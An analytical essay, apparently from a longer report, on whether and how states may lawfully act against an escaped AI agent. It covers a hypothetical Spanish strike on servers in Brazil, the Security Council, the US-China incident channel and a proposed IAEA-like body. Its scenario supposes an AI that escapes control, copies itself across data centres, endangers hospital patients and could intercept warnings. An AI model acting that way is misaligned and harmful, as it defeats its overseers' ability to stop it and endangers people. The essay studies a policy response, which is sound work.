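Spain would probably justify a strike with the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that a victim may use force against attackers who are not part of any state if the country they operate from won't or can't stop them. The United States used this argument in September 2014 when it told the UN why it was bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

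Supporters say that without the doctrine, a victim would have to put up with attacks whenever the host government was weak or complicit. They also point to the Security Council's resolution of 12 September 2001, which affirmed the right of self-defence after attacks by a terrorist group. Critics reply that Article 51 was written for attacks by states, as the ICJ seemed to say in an advisory opinion in 2004. Mexico, Brazil and other governments have questioned the doctrine at the UN. They have reason to worry, because a powerful country would usually decide whether a weaker one was unable to act.

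Even a lawyer who accepts the doctrine should hesitate to apply it here, because Brazil has police, courts and engineers, and no reason to protect the agent. If Brazil needed two days to get a warrant while patients were dying, Spain might call it unable to act, but the doctrine doesn't say how much delay counts as inability. Spain would also have to show that a strike was necessary and proportionate. That would be difficult if the agent had probably copied itself elsewhere, or if Brazilian hospitals also used the building Spain wanted to strike.

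Spain could ask the Security Council instead. The council can act against a threat to peace even if no state caused it. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in Africa such a threat. A resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it.

The UN Security Council could authorize force against servers in Brazil, which has no veto. If the servers were in Virginia or Shanghai, the United States or China could veto any such order, and the most powerful computers are in those two countries. The General Assembly could still recommend action, but it could not compel the host government to accept it.

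The quickest lawful solution is for Spain to ask the Brazilian government to shut the machines down. A capable host government can do this while causing much less damage than a missile would.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been trying to arrange that sort of call since 2023, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at the first talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to export controls. But that November the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both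 governments.

On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue about AI and a separate "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

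In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but a warning might come too late to prevent deaths.

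Triolo also said that each government would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without that requirement, Washington might have nothing to pass on. Even the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting deadline would be too long for an urgent warning.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development on 12 November. It isn't clear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

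Neither the United States nor China has said that a warning from one would oblige the other to act. If China reported that an agent was attacking it from a data centre in Texas, American officials would still need one of the domestic powers to stop the agent, and most of those powers are doubtful.

### Should an international body decide?

The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, two days before the channel was announced. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke. Amodei asked for common testing standards and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for governments to license the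 most advanced systems. None of these proposals would let an international body order a shutdown or a strike.

UN Security Council members disagreed about how much authority to share. France wanted an international framework to regulate AI, and China called for emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. The United States opposed a global regulator. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes President Trump telling the General Assembly a day earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

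An international authority would have some advantages. Beijing would be more likely to believe an inspector from a neutral agency than an American general, and Brazil might accept a shutdown request from a body it had joined. Small countries that couldn't trace an attack themselves could also ask it for help. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has supported creating an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and can report violations to the Security Council but has no power to attack the sites.

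The objections are also serious. Companies and governments would have to give the agency secrets about their models, and a leak could help criminals or rivals. Voters could not dismiss its director. Above all, the United States and China would have to let it give orders about machines on their own territory, and neither has offered to. An agency that only verified evidence and passed on urgent requests would be easier to create. It would also fill the most obvious gap in the worked case, where Spain and Brazil have no one they both trust to say where the attack is coming from.

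### Speed, error and escalation

A country acting alone can move fastest, at least if its forces have already planned the attack. But it relies entirely on its own evidence, and the country it hits may retaliate. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could cause a far worse disaster than the one the attack was meant to stop.

Warning the host country first might delay a strike by an hour, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the target. The people running a forbidden project could use the hour to move their model weights or prepare their air defences. With an escaped AI, the host usually wants the system stopped as much as the victim does, and its engineers may be able to switch off the right machines or point out that the victim has identified the wrong building. The chance that the AI will intercept the warning is a weak reason to strike without giving one.

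The Security Council is slower. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened in August 1990, but did not authorise force until the end of November. But delay can be useful when the case for force rests on bad intelligence. In February 2003 the United States presented the council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be badly wrong, and could not win enough support for a resolution authorising war. It invaded despite the council's doubts.

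Governments should first ask the host country to shut down an escaped system, and countries with large data centres should agree in advance how quickly they will respond. An attack without the host's consent or the Security Council's authorisation would be defensible only if people were already dying, the host had been told and could not stop it, and the attacker had good evidence that destroying that site would end the danger. An attack on an AI that can copy itself will rarely meet the last condition. If a forbidden project has not yet hurt anyone, there is normally time to send inspectors, and a government that bombs first will find it hard to prove afterwards that it was right.
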